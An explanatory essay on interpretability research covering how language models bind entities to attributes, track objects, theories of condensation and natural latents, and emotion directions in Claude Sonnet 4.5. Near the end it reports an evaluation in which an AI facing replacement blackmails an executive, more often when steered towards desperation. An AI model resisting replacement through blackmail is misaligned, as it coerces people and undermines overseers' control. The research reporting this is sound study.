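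The architecture mattered much less, since a plain network without attention also reached 100 per cent. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data, rather than the transformer's design, is the main cause of such mechanisms. In a related task, networks had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. Some networks with small vocabularies first learned a solution based on word statistics, and learned the more abstract one only after much longer training.

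This is good evidence about why a network would separate the link between two words from the words themselves, but weaker evidence about individuals, because every sequence had exactly two pairs and the second pair was always the third and fourth words. A tag meaning only "third and fourth words" would have passed the same test, especially in the plain network, which has separate weights for each position. Adding filler words of varying length, as Dai and colleagues did, would show whether these networks had learned anything more general.

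### Reading out whole statements

A list of active concepts cannot show who did what or, in Chalmers's example, whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of the propositions a system represents and whether it treats each one as a belief, a goal or something else. He mentions as an early step the propositional probes that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, which use binding to combine separate concepts into statements.

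The method has two stages. First, ordinary probes read the activation at each position and identify the concepts there, such as Alice, Bob, France and Thailand. Then the researcher compares the part of each activation that holds the tag. For a name with activation *x* and a country with activation *y*, the comparison can take the form

score = (Px) · (Qy),

where *P* and *Q* keep only the directions used for tags. If Alice and France both have −1 there and Bob and Thailand both have +1, the score is +1 for Alice with France and for Bob with Thailand. It is −1 for the other two combinations. The probe then outputs *lives in (Alice, France)* and *lives in (Bob, Thailand)*. Like the quadratic probe for image patches, it uses a product because the answer depends on whether two values agree.

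Such a readout could reveal that a model represents something other than what it writes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and a later sentence adds that the person living in Canada is female. The CEO is therefore female, but a model that relied on stereotypes would connect "female" with the nurse. The concepts *nurse*, *CEO* and *female* are active in both cases, but a probe that reads the binding can tell the cases apart.

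The results on unconnected objects and boxes are a reason for caution about probes that only compare tags. If tags mark order even where a text does not relate two things, such a probe will output statements that the text doesn't contain. For example, it would report that the apple is in Box E because both were mentioned first. It also can't identify the relation, since a match between Alice and France does not show whether she lives there or wants to visit. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* describes a richer structure that may help, a region of activation space that works like a table with a row for each entity and a column for each relation. Each cell records which entity is involved and how. The overall structure survived changes to the order of the text, although its location in activation space varied between contexts.

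One position can also hold information about two individuals. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models represent the traits of the current and previous entities in separate slots, along nearly perpendicular directions. A probe trained to detect that the current person is tall would therefore miss that the previous person is tall. A researcher who counted directions would find two for "tall", though the model may have a single concept of tallness that it uses in two roles. The slot for the previous entity has limited uses, and the models studied struggled with a task that seems to require several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models could do the task, so they may have developed better methods of binding.

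### When the contents change

In the examples so far, each person has stayed in one country and each object in one box. A model that represents an individual should also be able to keep track of that individual through changes.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for separate records of individual objects in BART and T5. Some of their texts stated the contents of several beakers and then described changes to them, and a probe had to determine what each beaker contained at the end. The probe averaged the activations at the eight tokens that first described a beaker, compared this average with the encodings of sentences about the amount and colour in that beaker, and chose the best match. Because the models' encoders read a text in both directions, the activations at those early tokens could include information about later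 changes. If they did, the model would have something like a file for each beaker, kept at the beaker's first mention.

The states were decodable, but Kim and Schuster showed in 2023 that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases (described in Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*). For example, a beaker that nobody touches still contains what the first sentence put there, so a probe can get it right by reading that sentence back. Only beakers whose contents change can show whether a model tracks them. Kim and Schuster therefore designed a task with boxes and objects that move, and judged models by their answers. Models with up to 175 billion parameters that were trained only on text failed the task. Among the models they tested, the ability first appeared in GPT-3.5, which had also been trained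 extensively on code.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how successful models do such tasks. Their texts put objects in seven boxes, then add, remove and move some of them, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of probes on the model's internal representations at the last word. The first predicted which box each object was in, and the second predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was less than 30 per cent accurate in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The second was nearly 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

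The model therefore seems to gather what it needs about one box once it is clear which box matters, rather than carry a running record of all the boxes. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has almost the whole board in its activations at the latest move. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model works through the changes one after another in successive layers, which should make earlier states of the box easiest to read in earlier layers. They found no such sequence and conclude that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel.

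Adding an object works much like the original binding, with the same directions for order information but partly different attention heads. To remove an object, the model uses a "remove tag", which has a different function from a binding ID. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model adds this tag to the activation at "jar", which later makes it less likely to output "jar". When the researchers erased the tag, the model listed the jar as if nobody had removed it.

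Probes alone would have been misleading here. They detected that this jar was gone from this box more accurately at the box number than at the word "jar", but erasing that information at the box number did not make the model include the jar in its answer again. The model did not use this more precise information to produce its answer, even though it was available.

### Two pills

A mark on the word "jar" works in the usual test because there is only one jar, so removing it from Box 2 has the same result as removing every jar. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail in three kinds of text where the results differ. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left an object out of its answer.

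| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is told to remove an object from a box that it isn't in | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain objects with the same name, and one of the objects is removed | 56 | 27 |
| Someone removes an object, then puts it into another box | 62 | 1 |

The second row is the most direct test of whether a model tracks individuals. One pill is in Box 0 and another is in Box 3. After somebody removes the pill from Box 0, Box 3 still contains one, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in more than half the cases. The model's mark applied to the name "pill", so it affected both pills. When the researchers erased the mark in the failed cases, the missing pill came back about three quarters of the time for both models, so the mark was a cause of the errors.

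The larger model made fewer of these errors, and almost none when an object returned. Tang and colleagues found signs that it may also use information about particular boxes, but the effect was too weak to cancel the general mark. Their experiments don't show how much further the errors fall in more capable models.

People also make mistakes when they track objects through a story. Drożdż and Heilbron compared models with 48 people on short stories in which a character tidies a room and moves objects between places such as a bag and a drawer. When people had to name an object's final location, their accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent for one object in one place to 65.0 per cent for three objects that move between three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored close to 100 per cent at every level of difficulty.

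Even Pythia 410M, a small model, reached human accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. The models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points when the researchers replaced the objects with invented words or unlikely things such as volcanoes, so the models did not rely on knowing where people usually keep objects such as keys. The human readers had only 40 seconds for each story and 15 for the answer, and might have done better with more time.

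In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the stories are easier than the boxes in that one can always answer by finding the last sentence that moves or places the object and reading where it went. A model that is good at looking things up could do this without following the object through the story. Every object also has its own name, so the test cannot distinguish a model that tracks individuals from one that tracks names. A model could therefore score highly on this test and still fail on the two pills.

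### What a tag counts

On present evidence, a binding ID mostly reflects an individual's place in a list. Adding filler words changes the individual's position in the text but not the ID. The ID is also more than a copy of the name. Feng and Steinhardt used texts in which Carol from Italy likes one hobby and Carol from Japan likes another. Swapping the two Carols' IDs swapped their hobbies in nearly every case, so the model had a separate ID for each Carol.

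A model could have produced that result either by tagging each individual or by numbering the statements, since each Carol had her own statement. The repeated statements that Dai and colleagues used count against the simplest form of numbering, because a repetition did not take up a new place. They also tried texts with several objects in one box, and found that related objects and boxes tended to be closer on the order direction. But these texts dealt with one box at a time, so the objects and boxes were in the same overall order. Place in the list would explain the closeness even if the model had no tag for the box itself.

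To test whether a model tags individuals or places in a list, researchers need a text that returns to one individual after mentioning another. Suppose the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, and the map is in Box Z. If the model tags boxes, the coffee and the map should share a tag that differs from the stone's, whereas if it tags places in the list, all three objects should have different tags. An experimenter could swap the tags of Box Z and Box M at the question, then ask for everything in Box Z. The answer should change from the coffee and the map to the stone if the model tags boxes, but the swap should affect only one of Box Z's two objects if it tags places.

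The sentence about the CEO is a harder version of the same test, because "the person living in Canada" refers to the same individual by a new description. A model that has a tag for that individual should use it at both mentions, even though no word in the description matches "CEO". The example of the two pills tests whether a model can keep two things apart when they share a name. Counting tags would make sense as a way of counting individuals only if a tag passed both tests and controlled the model's answers in both.

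## Which text positions a concept is about: a proposed measure

A binding ID belongs to one person or attribute at a time. Other information, such as a passage's topic or language, is about many words at once. Because attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, a researcher might be able to read both "the topic is animals" and "the second word is *dog*" from the activation at the last word of a text. The first is about every word and the second is about only one. A direction in activation space doesn't show this difference, so researchers also need the scope of each piece of information, which is the set of text positions it is about.

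Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) defines a concept as a piece of information together with its scope, meaning the text positions it is about. The topic of a text and "the second word is *dog*" therefore both count as concepts. This definition is broader than the usual one, in which *dog* is one concept with many instances. The theory measures how well somebody has organised the information in some data, but it doesn't include a procedure for finding a good organisation.

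### The cost of a question

Demski (2025) reviews the theory in *Condensation* and explains the measure by imagining an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The measure counts only the amount of text in those notebooks, and less is better.

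For a text, a typical question is "What are words 1 and 2?" Let X_i be the word at position *i*, and let Y_S be the contents of the file with scope *S*. All information with the same scope goes in the same file. The reconstruction condition is that, for every position *i*,

X_i is a function of the files Y_S whose scopes include *i*.

The cost of a question about a set of positions *B* is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T whose scope T contains S and more),

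where the sum covers all files whose scopes overlap *B*. H is again uncertainty in bits. The clerk always fetches the wider files along with a narrower one, so the narrower one only has to add what they leave open. Eisenstat calls this the conditioned score. It can never be lower than H(X_B), the information in the words themselves, because the files must determine those words. If the two are equal for every question, the files form a perfect condensation.

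Suppose a fair coin decides whether a three-word text is about animals or tools. Each word is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability if it is tools. The text contains four bits of information: one for the topic, which all three words share, and one specific to each word. The table gives the number of bits needed to answer some questions under four ways of organizing this information.

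| Question about | Each word separately | Topic at {1,2,3} | Topic at {2,3} | Everything in one file | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If each word has its own two-bit file, the clerk reads 4 bits to answer a question about two words, because the topic is in both files. Filing the topic once, at the scope {1,2,3}, reduces this to 3 bits, which is the minimum. If the topic is filed at {2,3} instead, the clerk can't use that file to rebuild word 1, so the file for word 1 must also contain the topic. The clerk then reads one bit more than necessary for any question about word 1 together with another word.

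A single file for everything takes only 4 bits, the minimum possible, but the clerk has to read all of it to find one word. Ordinary compression minimizes only total length, so a single file meets its goal. *Condensation and relevance*, a later post by Demski, describes the property that condensation adds as "local relevance", meaning that small parts of the information are enough to answer typical questions.

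Any excess cost has two possible sources. If Y_B stands for all the files the clerk fetches,

score(B) − H(X_B) = duplication + H(Y_B | X_B).

Duplication is the difference between the score and H(Y_B), the total information in those files. The last term is irrelevant information, meaning information in the files that the words in question don't determine. The question about words 1 and 2 has one bit of duplication when the topic is at {2,3}, and the question about word 1 has two bits of irrelevant information when everything is in one file. In a perfect condensation both terms are zero for every question, so any single word within a file's scope must determine what the file contains.

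Demski notes that a perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Suppose the first two words of a text are each "red" or "blue" at random, and the third is "same" or "different" depending on whether they match. Any two words determine the remaining one, so the text has two bits of information. But knowing one word doesn't help you predict another, so no file can hold information that two words share. Each word needs its own one-bit file, and answering a question about all three means reading 3 bits. In Othello, a disc's colour, its owner and the player about to move are related in the same way. Binding also depends on whether two values match, so condensation may be least useful for the relations that distinguish individuals.

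### What is the topic about?

To apply the measure to a trained network, researchers have to assign a scope to each feature they find. In an exploratory test in 2026, one researcher trained a small four-layer transformer on the three-word texts. A linear probe recovered the topic from its activations with perfect accuracy, but this didn't determine the topic feature's scope. An activation at the last word depends on every word in the text, so defining scope by what the activation depends on would give every feature found there the same scope.

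Alternatively, scope could be based on correlation, so that a feature's scope includes every position whose word has mutual information with the feature. The topic correlates with all three words, so its scope is {1,2,3}, and every question has its minimum cost.

The other alternative is causal attribution, in which the researcher removes the feature and checks which predictions get worse. Removing the topic makes the model predict words 2 and 3 less accurately, but doesn't change its prediction of word 1, which it makes before reading anything that could reveal the topic. Under attribution, the topic's scope is therefore {2,3}, which requires an extra bit whenever a question combines word 1 with another word.

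Correlation shows which words the feature carries information about, while attribution shows which of the model's predictions depend on it. These correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of information and use. The researcher used correlation because condensation is a theory about data. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network uses its features as the scopes suggest.

Correlation can also make a scope too wide. The feature "word 2 is *dog*" should have the scope {2}. But if word 2 is "dog", the topic is animals, so word 1 cannot be "hammer" or "saw". The feature therefore carries about 0.31 bits of information about each of words 1 and 3, and a simple correlation rule would give it the scope {1,2,3}. Taking the topic into account first removes this extra correlation. A better rule would therefore assign the widest features first and consider only the correlation that remains,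 but the number of possible scopes roughly doubles with each added word, from 7 for three words to 255 for eight and more than a million for twenty.

### Trying the score on language models

The same researcher then used the score to compare features found with a sparse autoencoder, with principal components, and, as a control, with random directions. For most tests, the researcher ran about 50,000 short texts through a model, took the activation at the last word, and turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable by choosing a threshold. They used correlation to determine the scopes. The results show how much each set of features improves on storing every word separately.

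The first test used artificial data in which the true concepts were known. Eight positions shared seven yes-or-no concepts, each "yes" 15 per cent of the time. One concept was about all eight positions, two were about four positions each, and four were about neighbouring pairs. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that the true concepts would give, and it scored best with a threshold that made each feature active 15 per cent of the time. Principal components and random directions did much worse. But the concepts in this test were rare yes-or-no variables, the kind a sparse autoencoder is designed to find.

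The second test used GPT-2 Small and a smaller model on the first eight words of simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. The sparse autoencoder again did best, followed by principal components, but the gaps were smaller. Its top feature was active on "once upon a time there was a", while the top principal component mostly depended on whether the last word was a function word, like "the" or "to". The researcher also tested how well descriptions of the top eight features predicted when they were active. The average accuracy was 0.62 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.55 for principal components, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The "once upon a time" feature scored 0.95, so the sparse autoencoder's other seven features averaged only about 0.57.

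In the third test, principal components did clearly better than the sparse autoencoder. Each text had five random words from a pool of 50, followed by the first word again. GPT-2 Small correctly continued with the second word 75 per cent of the time. The information shared by positions 1 and 6 is the identity of the repeated word, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits to specify. Only four yes-or-no features could be used to describe it. The sparse autoencoder's features were of the kind "word 1 is *gym*" and "word 1 is *pen*", each active on about 2 per cent of texts. Four such features provide about 0.56 bits, because usually none of them is active. Each principal component was active for about 20 per cent of the words in the pool, so four of them would provide about 2.9 bits if they were independent.

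The sparse autoencoder had split one 50-way choice into separate features, and giving it 50 features instead of four might have reversed the result. The researcher argues that, under the theory, there should be a single concept with scope {1,6}, so this kind of splitting should produce many features with the same scope. If that holds in general, it would help researchers count concepts. For example, they could record the seven weekday features of a sparse dictionary as one variable with seven values.

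But a single file can hold more than one concept in the ordinary sense. If the three-word texts could be in English or French, language and topic would have the same scope and so would share a file. The number of files would not change, even though the texts would now differ in two independent ways.

The theory also works poorly for individuals when the positions are fixed. Anna's dog may be word 3 in one text and word 40 in another, so no fixed set of positions is about the dog across many texts. This probably explains why none of the methods noticeably improved the score on random web passages. The stories, which tend to open with the same phrases, did show some shared structure. Phrases or mentions might work better than word positions. Eisenstat is also developing a version based on the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. That version could apply to a single text,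 with a separate scope for each character's mentions, though in general nobody can compute that length exactly.

### When two people must find the same variable

Condensation is meant to do more than rank methods. Its main theorem gives conditions under which two people who organise the same data in their own ways end up with the same concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell have a related theory with a simpler theorem based on the same idea.

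Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations equally well but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but that isn't itself one of the observations. The agents agree on how to divide the data into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the parts, so once its value is known, the parts are independent. Alice wants to be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses. She can be certain of this only if hers is a *natural latent*, which meets two conditions:

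- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

For the first two words in the example, the topic is a natural latent. You can infer the topic from either word, and once you know it, knowing one word doesn't help you predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature from any one of several well-separated chunks of the gas, and the detailed states of the chunks are independent given the temperature.

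To prove the exact case, suppose Alice's variable is A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and fix any value of Bob's variable. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both are equal to A, and a variable is independent of itself only if it is constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. The condition is also necessary, because Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob may also choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well.

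The result also holds approximately. Suppose "bat" replaces both "dog" and "saw", since it can be an animal or a piece of equipment. Half of all words are now "bat" and don't reveal the topic, so a single word leaves half a bit of uncertainty about it on average. With ten words in each part, the uncertainty falls to about 0.001 bits, because the topic is unclear only if all ten are "bat". *Natural Latents*, the forum post that accompanies the paper, similarly recommends grouping observations into large chunks.

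The post also corrects an earlier claim. Wentworth and Lorell had worked with a weaker kind of latent variable, which may remain partly random given the observations. They thought they could prove that whenever a latent variable of this kind approximately exists, one of the stronger kind does too. The proof had a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose the first two words are also either both singular or both plural, independently of the third word. The topic then no longer explains everything the first two words have in common. Adding grammatical number to the variable breaks redundancy, because it can't be inferred from the third word. Condensation can describe information that only some positions share, by putting the topic at {1,2,3} and grammatical number at {1,2}.

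The agreement theorem for perfect condensations compares two sets of files, *Y* and *Z*, for the same words. For any scope *S*, the files in *Y* whose scopes are *S* or wider determine the corresponding files in *Z*, and vice versa. For example, when *S* = {1,2}, words 1 and 2 each determine the files in *Y* whose scopes include both positions. In *Z*, the files needed to rebuild word 1 and those needed to rebuild word 2 are independent once the files common to both groups are known. By the same reasoning as before, those common files must contain the information in those *Y* files.

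The files need not match one by one, however. One person could use a private bit that is 1 for "cat" and "hammer", and another could use a bit that is 1 for "cat" and "saw". Neither bit determines the other on its own, but either does when combined with the topic, which is in the wider file. Similarly, anyone who knows whose turn it is in Othello can convert "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", and back. The theorem would therefore count these two descriptions of the board as equivalent, although the difference between them decided whether linear probes worked.

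### What happens when the files are imperfect

No organisation of real text is likely to be perfect. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) discusses a more general theorem that limits how uncertain one person's variables can be given the other's. The limit is useful if both people have "almost perfect" condensations. Such a condensation has a limited number of latent variables, each of which can be recovered from enough of the positions in its scope. Different groups of variables are also nearly independent given the variables they share.

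If the scopes within each condensation are also different enough from one another, the two people's latent variables should match one to one. Without this condition, a small set of one person's variables should determine each of the other's. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Two people can each describe the walk by recording its value at times they choose, starting with a rough outline and filling in the detail. If they choose different times, each value in one description can be predicted fairly well from a few values in the other, but the values don't pair up naturally. Neither description is the correct one, so even two people who understand the walk equally well could disagree about how many concepts it involves.

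The same problem is likely whenever patterns of similar sizes overlap. Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, with one variable for its overall shape and others for the branches. If a branch is large, the tree's shape may be impossible to know without seeing that branch. The topics of chapters, paragraphs and sentences may overlap in the same way.

### How far this answers Quine

Models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions, a problem that Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell accept this and identify variables that can still be translated between such models. If a variable in one model is a natural latent, any other such model that meets their assumptions contains the information needed to compute it.

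Natural latents do help with rabbit stages. Suppose two photographs, taken a minute apart, show the same brown rabbit. Either photograph shows the colour of its fur, but the second doesn't show its exact posture in the first. A natural latent over the photographs would therefore describe something that lasts rather than a momentary stage. But "there is a rabbit here" and "there are undetached rabbit parts here" are always true together, so they are the same variable. The theorem guarantees a translation between the two descriptions but gives no reason to prefer either, so the part of Quine's argument about what a word refers to still stands.

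The guarantee also sets no limit on how complicated the translation can be. Bob could use the raw text of the first half of a document as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would still be a function of it. The translator would then have to work out the topic from the raw text, as a powerful probe can, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that Bob's model represents the topic.

### Do different learners converge?

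The conclusions of these theorems hold if two learners meet certain conditions, but the theorems don't show whether trained networks meet them. Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is the usual outcome, at least to a large extent. They point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that people already share most of the concepts before they hear the names. They also cite the many recognisable concepts in neural networks, researchers' success in merging parts of different networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different networks' internal representations are becoming more alike.

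However, these networks learned from photographs and texts that people made, often from overlapping collections. Shared data and similar training methods could explain why their representations are similar, so the similarity doesn't show that every capable learner would find the same ones. There is also a selection effect, because researchers more readily notice the edge and curve detectors that recur across image models than units that respond to an odd mixture of things in a single model. More varied data might make the networks' representations more similar, but the data would still come from instruments that people designed and cover things people thought worth recording.

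In the gas example, temperature is a natural latent only for an observer who divides the gas into large enough chunks. A large chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, but the speed of one molecule does not. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division, and the agreement theorem for condensation likewise assumes that both people start with the same variables.

This matters most for learners with different goals. Demski suggests treating the initial variables as the questions someone wants to answer. If a translation system and a plagiarism detector are meant to answer different questions, the agreement theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem covers networks of any architecture whose features score well enough, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular kind of network will have such features. The score counts only the information the clerk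 has to fetch, not the computation needed to use it. Demski finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial and doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. Training a network to predict the next word doesn't directly reward keeping its information in separate files.

The 2026 experiments compared scores but did not check whether two sets of features with good scores contained the same concepts, so they did not test the agreement theorem, as the researcher acknowledges. In a later survey of research directions, Eisenstat focuses on the mathematics and asks for less artificial examples.

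The researcher proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different starting points and checking whether their main concepts agree. Paulo and Belrose found low match rates, but they compared individual directions, and the theorem allows the same information to be divided differently, so their result doesn't answer this question. A suitable test would be to train many dictionaries, measure how much information each pair shares at each scope and above, and check whether pairs with better scores agree more. Repeating the test on networks with different architectures and training data would show whether any agreement extends beyond a single model.

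## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5: which emotion, and whose

An emotion usually belongs to someone, unlike the topic of a text. If a direction for fear is active while a chat model reads a worried message, the fear might be the user's, that of somebody the user mentions, or part of the reply the model is about to write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, then tried to find out whose emotions the directions track.

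### Directions for 171 words

Like the Jacobian lens, the method starts from a list of words, but these words all name emotions or similar states, from "happy" and "afraid" to "nostalgic" and "smug". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Each story followed a character who felt that emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

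The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m_e is the average for emotion *e* and m̄ is the average across all the emotions, the direction for *e* is

v_e = m_e − m̄.

Every emotion has stories on the same topics, so most of what is specific to the topics cancels out.

The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found enough of their top principal components to explain half the variance. They then projected these components out of each emotion direction.

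Suppose the average for "afraid" is (6, 4, 2) and the average across emotions is (2, 3, 2). The difference is (4, 1, 0). If the neutral dialogues vary mainly along (0, 1, 0), perhaps because some of them contain computer code, removing that component leaves a cleaned direction of (4, 0, 0). The main findings also held without this removal.

There are 171 directions because the list had 171 words, including "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified". Words with similar meanings have similar directions. The researchers sorted the directions into ten clusters, which formed recognisable families such as sadness, grief and melancholy, but they chose the number of clusters themselves. The two largest components of variation among the directions correspond roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlations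 with human ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Together, the two components explain 41 per cent of the variation, so the directions differ in other ways too. These results don't establish how many separate emotion concepts the model has. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this structure surprising, and they expect a simple embedding model to produce something similar.

### What the directions respond to

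On a large collection of other documents, each direction was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. Directions also raised the probability of related words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". The researchers then wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a person who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The directions' activity generally matched the intended emotion, although "loving" was also active for all of them, probably because the model was about to reply sympathetically.

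Another check changed little more than the dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, that a user reports taking. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the reading for "afraid" rises and the one for "calm" falls. In one version, the researchers compared doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams layer by layer. Early layers showed no clear difference at the number itself, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher for the larger dose. Since the other words are identical, the difference must come from combining the number with the rest of the message.

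In this version of the example, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more pills. The "terrified" direction is active on the user's words, even though nobody in the conversation has expressed terror. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. So the direction may sometimes represent a property of an event, that it is frightening, rather than a person's fear.

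### From directions to choices

To test whether Claude uses the directions, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked it to choose between them in pairs, with each pair in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions). They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion direction was active at the words describing the activity. Activities with higher readings for "blissful" tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those with higher readings for "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

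Next came an intervention known as steering. The researchers added an emotion direction to the activations at the descriptions of half the activities, left the other half alone, and asked for all the choices again. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that scores *d* points more than another wins with probability

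1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An option with even odds of being chosen would win about 77 per cent of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15 per cent of the time after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion closely matched how its reading had originally correlated with the score (r = 0.85). Steering that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

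The model's choices therefore depend on these directions, but the experiment does not show what the added emotion was about. The researchers steered only at the description of the activity, so the "blissful" direction could have made the activity seem blissful or represented the Assistant's own reaction to it. Either would make the activity more attractive.

Steering also changed behaviour, and the effect depended on the emotion. In one evaluation, Claude plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Mild steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, while equally mild steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common,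 so the "desperate" representation does not simply stand for feeling bad.

### The user's emotion or the reply's

In many conversations a suitable reply matches the user's mood, which makes it hard to tell whose emotion a reading reflects. The researchers therefore wrote eight messages for which the user's emotion and the reply's should differ. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended. The user presumably feels hopeful, while a good reply would express concern. Readings at the full stop near the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

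The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. The readings at the colon predicted this average better than the readings at the full stop did (r = 0.87 against 0.59). So by the time Claude starts to write, the active emotions are mostly those of the coming reply.

The three correlations are hard to combine. If they all came from the same set of readings, then 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to

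0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59,

exactly the value reported. The readings in the reply would then have to be an almost perfect mixture of those at the full stop and those at the colon, which is unlikely in real data. The figure of 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of emotions, so it is a rough guide to how separate the user's emotions and the reply's are. The comparison of 0.87 with 0.59 is safer, because both figures concern the same replies.

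Even so, some of the 0.87 correlation may come from what all of Claude's replies have in common. "Loving" rose at the colon for all eight messages. If the correlation pools many emotions, it could be high even if the model prepared the same warm tone for every reply. Computing it for one emotion at a time, over many more messages, would show how well the emotion representations at the colon predict differences between replies.

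### Emotions that return with a person

The readings change from phrase to phrase within a message. Suppose two messages describe an anniversary party in identical words, but one first says that the user's marriage has been going well and the other that it has been going badly. In early layers, the party description produces almost the same readings in both messages, but in later layers the "happy" reading stays higher in the first. Negation shows a similar pattern. At the emotion word, early layers give similar readings for feeling an emotion and "not feeling" it, but in late layers the reading for the negated emotion falls nearly to zero.

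The researchers also wrote 16 short texts in which one person has one emotion, a second person has another, and a later statement mentions both again. When that statement mentions a friend described earlier as calm, even just as "her", the reading for "calm" is low in early layers and rises in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. The model must therefore have some way of linking each person to their emotion, perhaps through binding IDs, but the readings alone can't show what that link is. If swapping the two people's IDs also swapped their emotion readings at the later mentions, that would be good evidence for binding IDs.

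The same direction can be active for the emotions of different characters in one text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example from the blackmail evaluation. The "desperate" direction is first active when Claude reads emails in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his affair quiet, and again when Claude, playing the assistant, works out that it has seven minutes left and decides on blackmail. A high average for "desperate" over the whole transcript would not show which of the two was desperate.

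### The present speaker and the other speaker

Every conversation has at least two parties, so the model might have one set of emotion directions for the user and another for the Assistant. To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with an emotion chosen at random for each. They could then compute four directions for every emotion, depending on whose emotion it was and who was speaking. The four fell into two groups:

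| | While the user speaks | While the Assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" directions were very similar to each other, and so were the two "other speaker" directions. But present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were almost at right angles. So the direction for an angry user during the user's turn is close to the direction for an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn, and far from the direction for an angry user during the Assistant's turn.

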